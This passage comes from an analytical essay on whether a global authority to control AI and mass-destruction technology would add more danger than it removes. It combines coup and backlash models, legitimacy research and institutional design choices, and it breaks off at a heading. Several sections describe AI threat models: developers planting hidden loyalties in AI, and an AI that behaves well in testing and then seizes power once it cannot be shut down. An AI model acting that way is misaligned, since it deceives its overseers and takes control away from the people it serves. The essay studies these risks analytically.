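They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more, but they do not predict that this will happen.

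MacAskill and Moorhouse add that lie detectors could test the few people the regime still needed, and that advances in neuroscience might let it shape what its subjects want. They also describe two ways in which rapid progress in AI could lead to a world government. One country or coalition might become stronger than everyone else combined, or the great powers might agree to a common authority for fear of racing one another. Either kind of government could last a very long time, so they consider the design of its constitution enormously important. Most supporters of AI treaties have the second route in mind.

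*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a few people could take power in the first place. A head of state might replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him instead of to the law. The company that builds the AI, or one of its engineers, might give it a loyalty hidden from customers. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan the seizure of power, write propaganda and attack computer networks. All three would be easier if one project had a monopoly on the best AI. An international authority that prevented everyone else from building advanced AI would come close to creating such a monopoly if it kept its own project, and would be safer in this respect if it had none.

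### How automated rule could break down

Rulers with an automated army could still have disputes among themselves. If ten people share command of the army, six of them might use it against the other four, and if one person holds command, the others have to trust that person with their lives. Allies who expect to become unnecessary soon have a strong reason to act while they still command human soldiers, just as a state may attack an authority before it becomes too strong. The ruler may therefore be in most danger while machines are still replacing human soldiers. Palace coups could still happen afterwards, but they would make little difference to anyone else if the new ruler controlled the same machines.

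Theft is a more serious danger for an automated army than for a human one, because copies of the same software may all have the same flaw, whereas a stolen password could not make a million soldiers change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack might give the attacker control of an automated army, not just disable it. Secret loyalties in the software could also be hard to find, particularly if AI writes most of the code. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A ruler could reduce the risk by using several independently built systems that watched one another, but that would mean trusting several teams of builders, and the systems might end up under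 rival commanders.

Opponents could also have AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that swarms of small drones are currently much cheaper to build than to defend against, and estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. If defence remained this much more expensive, a ruler might be no safer than anyone else. But an authority created to control AI would be unusually well placed to stop opponents from using AI against it, because it would already know where the advanced chips were and who was using them. Under the MIRI draft, the public could keep using older models, but the enforcers would probably have better ones. If opponents did obtain AI dangerous enough to threaten the authority, that might itself be the catastrophe the authority was created to prevent.

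The argument's weakest assumption is that the AI will obey. Nisan Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, warns that current methods of aligning AI with the people it works for are not fully reliable, and that these problems will probably remain when AI is much more powerful. An AI system with goals of its own might behave well during training and testing, and seize power only when nobody could shut it down. A dictator who had replaced the army with such systems would have no human soldiers left to try to stop them.

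An AI that disobeyed a dictator would limit the dictator's power, but it would not help the dictator's subjects much, since it would not necessarily take their side. Developers could partly solve this by training military AI to refuse to fire on peaceful crowds, whoever gave the order. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers now provide, but only if the developers did it before the dictator took control and the dictator could not retrain the AI afterwards.

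None of these weaknesses would reliably return power to the public. Most might instead put a different small group, or the AI itself, in control.

### Who would control the enforcer?

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. They argued that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited remarks by Amodei, including one from February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI.

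Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to The Straits Times, Altman had said earlier that month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

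Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared rule by AI with autocracy, whose supporters have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He also warned against AI companies usurping power. His position on legitimacy is almost the opposite of Bostrom's remark that a global power might not need fully legitimate means. However, Bostrom was considering what might be necessary to avoid the devastation of civilisation, a case Amodei did not discuss.

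Amodei's reply distinguishes AI that governs people from AI that performs particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry is finding it increasingly difficult to keep the two apart. Policing is especially hard to classify. Scanning a street for a wanted man is a task, but deciding who should be wanted is part of governing, and a system that flags "suspicious" behaviour does some of both. In Bostrom's Panopticon, human officers would make the final decision, but about cases the AI had selected and mostly on information it had provided.

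Weapons raise the same difficulty. According to Mills, Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used such weapons first. Elected governments could control these weapons at first, but a later government might not respect the same limits, and there might be no soldiers left to object.

The companies were mostly arguing about whether humans or AI should be in charge. Keeping humans in charge doesn't rule out tyranny, because a dictator with a perfectly obedient army is a human in charge. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That is a sensible precaution against AI that pursues its own goals, but it doesn't settle whose oversight counts. A world government would have to decide that before it automated its police, because afterwards people might not be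 able to make it change its decision.

Suppose two world governments have the same technology. The first lets courts limit police searches, allows newspapers to report protests, and keeps human officers who can refuse orders. People there can find out how many others share their complaints, and protesting in a large crowd is reasonably safe, so this government will face marches and strikes, and perhaps secession movements. The second watches everyone and enforces its laws with obedient machines. Its subjects have more to complain about, but each may think, quite possibly correctly, that few others would dare to act.

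Kant and Wendt both expected bad government to provoke the unrest that ends it. With enough surveillance and automated force, a better government might face most of the unrest while a worse one survived. A lack of protest would then not be evidence of consent, and people could not rely on revolt to remove a bad world government.

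## When would an authority create more danger than it removes?

A world government could survive every revolt and still make the world more dangerous, if its policing created more mass killers than it stopped. A simple model shows how much backlash the policing could provoke before it increased the overall danger. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

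### The break-even point

Let *N* be the number of people in the world, *r* the share of them willing to attempt mass destruction, *c* the share of attempts that the police intercept, and *b* the factor by which backlash multiplies the number of attackers. If each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is

*N* × *r* × *b* × (1 − *c*).

Without policing or backlash, the number would be *N* × *r*, so policing lowers it only if *b* × (1 − *c*) is below 1.

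Suppose there are 8.2 billion people and *r* is one in a million, though Bostrom thinks the share of people who can't be deterred is plausibly higher. That makes 8,200 attackers. If the police intercept 99 percent of them, 82 succeed. But if the policing also provokes a hundredfold increase in attackers, to 820,000, then 8,200 succeed, as many as without any policing. With 90 percent interception, a tenfold increase would cancel the benefit.

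This overstates the authority's benefit, because national police forces already stop some attacks. If they now stop 90 percent, an authority that stops 99 percent would cut successful attacks by a factor of ten rather than a hundred, and a tenfold increase in attempted attacks would cancel the gain.

A hundredfold backlash is far larger than any found in the research on shelling and bombing. But the wars studied already had many rebels, whereas the model starts with one attacker per million people. If harsh policing turned another 99 people per million into attackers, about 0.01 percent of the population, *b* would be 100.

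An authority might begin to create more danger than it removes through the mass imprisonment that Bostrom expects frightened people to support. If it imprisoned a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, 8,200 plotters would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners. If each of those prisoners had ten close friends and relatives, and one in a thousand of these wanted revenge badly enough to attempt mass murder, there would be 8,200 new attackers, doubling the total.

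*b* could also be less than 1. The people Bostrom thinks might destroy a city include extortionists and those who just want to see what would happen. Some of them would presumably give up if they expected to get caught. He also thinks one attack would give other people the idea, so stopping the first might prevent several more.

### When one success is enough

Civilisation might survive the loss of 82 cities, but not the release of 82 pathogens that could each kill billions. If a single success is fatal, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of disaster is about

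1 − e^(−expected successes),

where e is roughly 2.718. For the same 8,200 attackers, this gives:

| Share intercepted | No backlash | Attackers double | Attackers increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 99.99 percent | 56 percent | 81 percent | Almost certain |
| 99.999 percent | 8 percent | 15 percent | 56 percent |
| 99.9999 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.6 percent | 8 percent |

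Intercepting 99 percent of attempts would reduce successes a hundredfold but still leave disaster almost certain, so people would live under intense surveillance and get almost no safety in return. To keep expected successes at 0.1, which means a risk of disaster just under 10 percent, the authority would have to intercept about 99.9988 percent of attempts, missing only one in 82,000. If backlash increased the number of attempts tenfold, it could miss only one in 820,000.

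Backlash might also grow as the policing gets stricter. Suppose the number of attackers doubles each time the authority cuts the share of attempts it misses by a factor of ten. Each cut would still reduce successful attacks by a factor of five. But to bring the expected number of successful attacks down to 0.1, the authority could miss only one attempt in about 11 million, and by then it would have created more than a million attackers.

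Nobody could confirm in advance that a police force was this good. To be 95 percent confident that the force missed fewer than one attempt in 82,000, the authority would need a record of about 246,000 attempts with no failures, 30 times the number of attackers in the example. Even ordinary interception rates are uncertain because, as Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) points out, failed and foiled plots are harder to study than completed attacks. Exercises with pretend attackers would help only if real attackers behaved the same way.

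The risk also accumulates over time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a similar two-parameter model to estimate how long a civilisation would last once thousands or millions of people could end it. If the expected number of successes is 0.1 per decade, it reaches 1 over a century, and the chance of disaster rises to 63 percent.

Some disasters could happen by accident. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who each have a "doomsday button" and a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99 percent per decade. Backlash against an authority would not make such accidents more common. But looking for malicious people would not prevent them, so the obvious remedy is to reduce the number of buttons.

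That remedy also works against attackers, at least for a while. The model counts everyone on Earth because the worst imaginable weapon is one that anyone could make. Bostrom notes that a new technology might at first require expertise found only in certain laboratories, so screening their staff more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. If only 100,000 people could carry out an attack, and they were no more malicious than average, the expected number of attackers would be 0.1 even without any policing. To achieve the same result across the whole population, police would have to intercept 99.9988 percent of attempts, and they would annoy far more people in the process.

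Laboratory workers may not be average, though. The FBI concluded that an American army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If screening rules are national, a determined attacker can also look for a country with laxer ones, so even this limited approach needs some global coordination.

### Why halving the number of attackers might achieve little

The model so far assumes that we know how destructive the weapon is. We don't know this before someone invents it, and small changes in the number of attackers then matter much less. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as "easy nukes", by only 5 or 10 percent.

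He doesn't show the calculation, but we can reconstruct it. Let *R* be the present number of attackers and *K* the number needed to devastate civilisation. A Type-1 vulnerability exists only if *K* is no larger than *R*. Halving the number of attackers then saves civilisation only if *K* is more than *R*/2, because otherwise the remaining half are still enough to devastate it.

Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude (each factor of ten) as about equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior in log space. A new weapon might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and we have little reason to favour one of these over another. On this scale, the distance from *R*/2 to *R* is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of an order of magnitude. If the possible values of *K* cover *D* orders of magnitude, the chance that halving the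 residual helps is therefore

0.30 / *D*.

This is 10 percent if *D* is three and 5 percent if *D* is six. Bostrom says only that the range covers "several orders of magnitude", but his figures correspond to three to six.

The same reasoning applies to backlash. If backlash doubles the number of attackers from 8,200 to 16,400, it adds risk only from weapons that need a number of attackers between those two figures. Doubling therefore adds about as much risk as halving removes, 5 to 10 percent of the original amount. A tenfold increase adds 17 to 33 percent. Policing that stops 99 percent of attempts cuts them by two orders of magnitude, which removes 33 to 67 percent of the risk, so it would still be well worth having if it doubled the number of attackers.

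So modest backlash is a weak objection to building up policing against dangers nobody has identified yet, but a much stronger one once a particular weapon exists and a single use would be fatal. If an authority had reduced the risk to 8 percent, doubling the number of attackers would almost double that risk.

### Rebels who do not want to destroy the world

The model should not count everyone who hates a world government as an attacker, because most terrorists have political aims that require people to be alive. Torres observes that the Irish Republican Army could hardly have won back Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) find only a few ideologies that might lead a group to attempt it. Some believers think the world must perish so that a better one can begin, some extreme environmentalists want to rid the planet of people, and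 one version of utilitarianism aims only to minimise suffering, which would end if everyone died. A hundred million people could demand independence from a world government without adding anyone to these groups.

But ordinary rebels could still make it easier for someone else to cause a catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential spoilers" for terrorists who sabotage the measures that protect humanity, sometimes without wanting the disaster to happen. An environmental group might, for example, wreck a project to cool the climate because it thought the project would harm nature. Opponents of a world government would have a strong reason to attack its monitoring network, because they would see it as the means of their oppression.

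In the model, this lowers *c* instead of raising *r*. Suppose the police stop every attempt in the places they can monitor, but rebels who want only self-rule have shut down monitoring for 1 percent of the world's population. If attackers are spread evenly, 82 of the 8,200 live there unmonitored. The moderate rebels could therefore add more danger than doubling the number of fanatics would.

Organised opponents are also harder to intercept than the model's isolated individuals. They can train one another to avoid detection, find people willing to hide them, and recruit inside the police. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, began as a religious organisation, ran for parliament, and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But conspirators have to communicate and share the same destructive aim. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman found these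 constraints somewhat reassuring, because it was much harder at the time for one person to threaten humanity than for a group. AI that can do the work of several experts makes them less reassuring.

Repression may also change what people want. Someone who joined a movement for self-government might care about little except revenge after the police killed their family. Even a movement with limited aims might seek a weapon of mass destruction if it saw no other way to defeat a world government. Its leaders might intend only to threaten its use, but they could lose control of the weapon or carry out the threat.

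#### What counterterrorism adds

Governments' experience with ordinary terrorism suggests that both *b* and *c* change over time. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British targets rose sharply for about three months but returned to their earlier average within about a year (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*). A temporary backlash is tolerable when each attack kills a few people, but if one attack could kill billions, three months of increased attacks might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

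Protecting one target can shift attacks to another. After American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but other hostage-takings rose over the next three years. Many of these were kidnappings, which caused more casualties. An authority that stopped 99.9988 percent of attacks with known pathogens might therefore push attackers towards something it was not looking for.

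A global authority would coordinate counterterrorism better than separate states. When one country strengthens its defences, terrorists may attack a less protected one instead. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that this happened to poorer countries after September 2001. And when one country goes after a terrorist group directly, others can benefit without contributing, so states tend to do too little. A single authority could protect everyone at once and share the costs, but it would also be the obvious target for everyone's anger.

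### Studying and reducing the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom treats the residual mostly as a fact of human nature. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks this overlooks how people come to belong to it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people in the residual. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which policing gradually becomes totalitarian, radicalises more people, and so creates a need for more policing.

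This backlash would matter most in the model because it creates people who want mass destruction. But a novel is not evidence of how common such backlash is, and Ćirković gives no estimate. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical ecology. Many millions of people have lived under totalitarian governments, and very few seem to have concluded that humanity should die.

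Ćirković wants researchers to study how people join the residual and how to bring them back, and wants governments to avoid measures that could drive more people into it. He proposes this in addition to Bostrom's policies, and accepts that something like the Panopticon may be necessary if we are unlucky enough. He also suggests mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers can identify a black ball before anyone invents it.

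Torres wants governments to study which kinds of people would choose which weapons. Someone who wants to end all suffering would look for a weapon that kills everyone, while someone who only wants to bring down industrial society might prefer a pathogen. Police could then watch for particular combinations of belief and expertise. Torres also mentions "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic and fair. A compulsory programme would probably provoke more opposition than surveillance would.

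Kallenborn and Ackerman propose that intelligence agencies make someone specifically responsible for groups with apocalyptic aims, including those that have not yet turned to violence. They acknowledge that this would be hard to reconcile with freedom of religion and speech. It would still affect far fewer people than universal monitoring, as long as the agencies did not treat every unusual sect as a threat.

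More targeted policing could also reduce the number of recruits. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Rosendorff and Sandler, 2004) models a government that decides how aggressively to fight terrorists, who then decide what kind of attack to make. More force weakens the terrorists but also creates grievances, so a government that responds too harshly can win them more followers. The best policy in the model is therefore to use less force than the government would if it ignored recruitment.

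Bostrom's arithmetic applies to all of these proposals. If halving the residual removes only 5 to 10 percent of the risk, even a good deradicalisation programme cannot replace other protections. It might still be worth funding, since it costs little and is unlikely to start a civil war.

### When one state matters more than thousands of people

The model suits plagues and homemade bombs better than a race to build superintelligence. Suppose 8,200 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing an AI catastrophe with the computers they can get. Together they create about a 0.8 percent risk. A government with enormous data centres and a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI creates more than ten times as much.

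Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, recommends combining the study of dangerous individuals with the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. In an AI race, those most responsible would probably be a few companies and governments, most of which would not have wanted a catastrophe.

The number of projects an authority stops can be a misleading measure of how much danger it removes. Suppose ten AI projects each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. An authority shuts down nine of them, but the tenth belongs to a government that refuses to stop, moves its work underground and drops its safety tests to finish before anyone can attack. If this raises the project's risk to 20 percent, a catastrophe is slightly more likely than when all ten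 were running.

The backlash that matters here comes from a government's fear of losing and depends little on how many citizens are angry. Large collections of chips are fairly easy to trace, so the authority would probably know about the tenth project. The difficulty would be stopping the state behind it, which might have nuclear weapons. Reassuring that one government could reduce the risk more than policing millions of people. This would change if small groups could use published models to design pathogens, because the danger would again come from individuals.

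### Comparing the total risks

An authority that prevents far more attacks than it provokes might still not be worth having, because it could start a civil war or lock in a bad regime that nobody could remove. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that, by the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a permanently stable regime based on AI surveillance would be an existential catastrophe. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that not all scholars accept such a broad definition.

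Both dangers would remain without a world government. Great powers could still fight one another, and a terrorist attack could frighten states into building a surveillance system that a tyrant later took over. Bostrom uses this as an argument for acting early, since a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it replaced a reckless one that would otherwise begin in a crisis. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and letting officials see only the information they need. Barnett and Scher think AI monitors could help protect privacy if the monitors' memories were wiped afterwards. Such safeguards would lower the risk of lock-in only if the people in charge could not remove them.

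A fair comparison counts all the serious risks with the authority and all those without it. Each number in the table is an invented percentage chance that a given disaster will be the first to happen in the next century, so the numbers in a row can be added. "Major war" means a war between great powers if there is no world government, and a civil war if there is one.

| Arrangement | Technological catastrophe | Major war | Lock-in | Total | Total if lock-in counts tenfold |
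|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 20 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 45 |
| Narrow controls on laboratories and chips | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 37 |
| World authority, little backlash | 4 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 59 |
| World authority, strong backlash | 12 | 10 | 8 | 30 | 102 |

With strong backlash, the authority still cuts the risk of technological catastrophe from 20 percent to 12, so it passes the break-even test. But the added risks of war and lock-in leave the world worse off than with no new controls.

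If backlash is weak, the result depends on how bad lock-in is compared with the other disasters. If they are all equally bad, the authority does best. Lock-in might be worse because it could last for ever, whereas survivors could rebuild after a plague or a war. If it is ten times as bad, narrow controls do best and the authority does worse than no controls. With these numbers, the authority becomes worse than no controls once lock-in is a little over five times as bad as the other disasters.

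For someone who expects the catastrophe to kill everyone, a permanent tyranny could be the lesser harm, because people living under it would at least be alive and it might end after all. That makes the case for a strong authority much better. This is one reason people who fear extinction from AI will accept powers that seem outrageous to people who expect a disaster on the scale of a world war.

The probability that the world is vulnerable matters just as much. If it is half what the table assumes, the authority prevents half as many catastrophes, but the risks of civil war and lock-in stay the same. The authority would then be worth having only if lock-in were less than three times as bad as the other disasters.

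## Can a strong global authority win consent and still act decisively?

Whether a world authority would be worth having depends heavily on how much backlash it provokes, which depends partly on its design. Vetoes, appeals and limits on its powers may make people more willing to accept it, but they also slow it down or let somebody block it. Its designers would have to look for the safeguards that win the most acceptance with the least delay.

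### A moral standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane set out conditions under which a global institution is morally legitimate, meaning that it has the right to rule. They reject three simpler tests. Requiring every state's consent would give a veto to tyrannies, which have no right to speak for the people they abuse. The consent of democracies means more, but a weak democracy has little choice about joining a body such as the WTO, and people outside democracies get no say. A test of global democracy can't be met for now, because there is no worldwide public used to discussing and deciding things together.

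They propose these conditions instead:

- *Ongoing consent of democratic states.* Members might, for example, have to reaffirm the founding treaty from time to time.
- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something valuable that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
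- *Integrity.* It must broadly keep to its own rules and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq did badly here, since more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle.
- *Openness to challenge.* It must give public reasons for its main decisions, supply the information outsiders need to judge them, and allow people to contest its goals and whom it answers to.

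Buchanan and Keohane treat secrecy itself as a bad sign, just as a buyer would distrust a used-car dealer who refused to let a mechanic inspect the car. An authority that had to keep dangerous knowledge secret could show its files to outside auditors with security clearance, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

They also had in mind institutions that mostly cannot coerce anyone. An authority able to bomb data centres should presumably meet a stricter standard, and even meeting that standard in full would not guarantee that people believed in the authority.

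### Can outsiders earn acceptance?

The sociologist Michael Hechter (2015) argues in *Legitimating Alien Rule* that people can come to accept foreign rulers who govern effectively and fairly. He considers rule effective when people have access to a growing economy and plenty of public goods suited to their culture, and fair when the rulers follow just procedures.

In an encouraging example from medieval Italy, many cities hired a *podestà*, a governor from another city, usually for a year, because rival local families would not trust one another to judge their disputes. A foreigner can be acceptable because he belongs to no local faction. This might also help an international inspector, although the cities chose their *podestà* and could send him home.

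Conquest is a harder test of whether a strong authority can win consent. Hechter and two colleagues compared Japanese colonial rule in Taiwan and Korea, and attributed the weaker resistance in Taiwan partly to fairer government and better opportunities for local elites. But Koreans may have resisted more because they had lost their own state, since Korea had been a kingdom for centuries while Taiwan had been a Chinese province.

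Hechter does not think foreign rule is usually benign. His *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine* (2021) discusses two of the worst famines in modern European history. In the *Conclusion* (2014) to his book *Alien Rule*, he observes that the idea of self-determination has undermined the legitimacy of foreign rule since the seventeenth century. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) doubts that good government is enough even at home, because she considers a government's trustworthiness at best a necessary condition for people to believe in its legitimacy, not a sufficient one. There is little evidence either way on the legitimacy of foreign rulers. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, remark that little evidence supports even the common assumption that such rulers lack legitimacy.

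An authority that prevents catastrophes has particular difficulty meeting Hechter's first condition, because people can't see a prevented plague the way they can see a new road or a growing economy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, partly solves this problem by also helping countries with nuclear medicine and power. An AI authority could similarly share medical AI with countries that accept its inspectors.

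### Do people care about procedures or results?

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested what gives people confidence in such organisations. In 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some read a single favourable statement about the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. They then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement.

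| What the statement was about | Type | Added confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening democracy within countries | Result | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Result | 0.38 |
| Solving problems effectively | Result | 0.37 |
| Equal say for countries | Procedure | 0.26 |

People evidently care about both procedures and results. All six effects are modest, but each came from one sentence.

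The findings for security are less encouraging for a preventive authority. When the statements concerned the UN's work on military conflict, only those about openness and support for democracy made a clear difference to confidence in it. Statements that the UN acted efficiently or solved problems made no clear difference, but each group was smaller, so the survey could have missed real effects. If the pattern holds, an authority that works in secret and points to its results would give up one of the few things that earn it confidence.

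Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say. The last row therefore doesn't show that people accept extra votes for great powers, since they may care little about perfect equality and still resent a veto.

*Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) extended the experiment to regional bodies such as the European Union and the African Union, and again found that both procedures and results matter. It stresses that few people have direct experience of international organisations, so their opinions depend a great deal on what politicians tell them. Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, said that the UN "has not prevented any war". Any politician could say the same of a preventive authority, even a fully successful one, because the public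 doesn't see the disasters it prevents.

Most people do not start out hostile to global governance. Ghassim, in *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, surveyed people in 17 countries and found that most did not regard it as highly undemocratic. But these surveys measure attitudes to organisations that rarely force anybody to do anything, and people may become less favourable once an authority sends inspectors.

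### Mutual restraint without a centre

Deudney would avoid much of this problem by having no central commander whom people need to trust. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes how states could restrain one another's nuclear weapons:

1. They list all their plutonium and enriched uranium, stop producing more plutonium, and cut back on enrichment. The world's whole stock would roughly fill a high-school gymnasium.
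2. They dismantle every deployed weapon, and no state or international body keeps any.
3. Each state keeps the means to rebuild its weapons, at heavily protected sites that the others monitor.
4. Several authorities have to agree before a state can use nuclear weapons, and states write matching limits into their constitutions.
5. Courts open to everyone can try leaders personally for breaking the rules, and any state may withdraw.

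If one state starts to rearm, the others see it and have time to rearm too. Deudney calls this lengthening the fuse. This arrangement also answers Waltz's argument better than any world government could, because it has no powerful centre for states to fight over.

In *The Philadelphian system*, an article first published in 1995, Deudney calls this kind of order, which is neither anarchy nor hierarchy, a "negarchy". The historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. That union lasted 74 years before breaking down in civil war, so it is mixed evidence for such an order. A legal right to leave, which Deudney's plan includes, might have prevented the war, but it would also have let the southern states keep slavery. With the same right, a state could leave an AI agreement and build superintelligence.

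In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig doubts that such an order could stay free of hierarchy. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so somebody would need strong powers to find them and disarm cheats. Craig thinks that enforcer would have to be the United States, and that Russia and China would therefore refuse. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 percent guarantee against cheating was inadequate. Today's nuclear powers seem no more trusting. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) write that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel, among others, feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that nobody can force them to.

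Deudney has become less hopeful too. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, he said he had once expected the use of a nuclear weapon to shock states into reform, but now thought it might lead to more arms racing and nuclear attacks.

For AI, the nearest equivalent may be the switches that Scher and colleagues mention, which would let two governments disable each other's chips. Mutual restraint works only if the other states can respond before a cheater gains a decisive advantage. Two nuclear powers can rearm at the same time, but if a state secretly finished a superintelligence, its rivals might have no time to restart their own projects.

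### Five design choices

#### A narrow mandate

Limiting an authority to a few dangers should mainly reduce secession and mass non-cooperation, and Ghassim and Pauli's survey suggests that it would also make the authority more popular. This limit would do less to prevent balancing if the authority could still disarm states.

The drawback is that a new danger may fall outside the mandate. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned using any poison as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals that states must declare did not include Novichoks. In November 2019 the members agreed to add them, and the change took effect in June 2020. A broad ban with lists that members can update is a sensible compromise, but AI would require much faster updates.

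#### Enforcement by national bodies

If national police carry out a global authority's decisions, most people will never meet a foreign officer, and there will be no central army whose generals could seize power. This should reduce both mass non-cooperation and the risk of defection at the centre. The European Union relies on national officials to apply nearly all of its law. But the evidence from occupied France that local rule reduces resistance turned out to be unreliable.

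National enforcement also depends on the government's honesty. The IAEA relies on states to account for their own nuclear material and sends inspectors to check. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq visited only declared sites, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in the same complex as those sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. Most countries have since accepted it.

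#### Divided control of data

*Structured transparency* means arranging information so that people can learn what they need to know and nothing else. Andrew Trask and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A sniffer dog, for example, can detect explosives in a suitcase without revealing what else is inside. In the late 1990s American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on equipment that could check a sealed container for weapons plutonium and show only a red or green light, though the governments never put it into regular use.

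This should reduce ordinary people's fear of surveillance and governments' fear of spies. The fear of spies is reasonable, since newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

An authority could also encrypt its data and divide the key among several bodies. Suppose five bodies each hold a part, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of blocking a justified request.

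| Bodies that must agree | Chance that corrupt bodies can unlock the data | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| Any three | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| All five | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring three of the five bodies protects well against abuse and rarely stops the authority from acting. The calculation assumes that the bodies are independent, which they would not be if one government appointed them all.

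A state can also use data as a bargaining chip. In February 2021 Iran began withholding recordings made by some IAEA cameras, and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The two countries did not reach a deal, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. No member should therefore have sole control of all the data about itself.

#### Courts and appeal

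Courts give people who think the authority has wronged them an alternative to fighting it. They should be most useful against backlash from punishing innocent people. Buchanan and Keohane mention the Security Council's blacklists as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. In 2001 the Council put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on its list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that this violated his rights. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review such cases and removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

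Eleven years is far too long to wait for justice, but the case also suggests a way to combine appeals with speed. The court accepted that officials may freeze assets without warning, so that the owner can't move the money first, as long as the owner gets a hearing afterwards. An AI authority could likewise be allowed to seal a data centre at once if it had to justify the decision to a judge within a week. The judge might sometimes reopen a dangerous site because the best evidence was too secret to use, so appeals would make enforcement somewhat less reliable as well as take time.

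#### Expiry and exit

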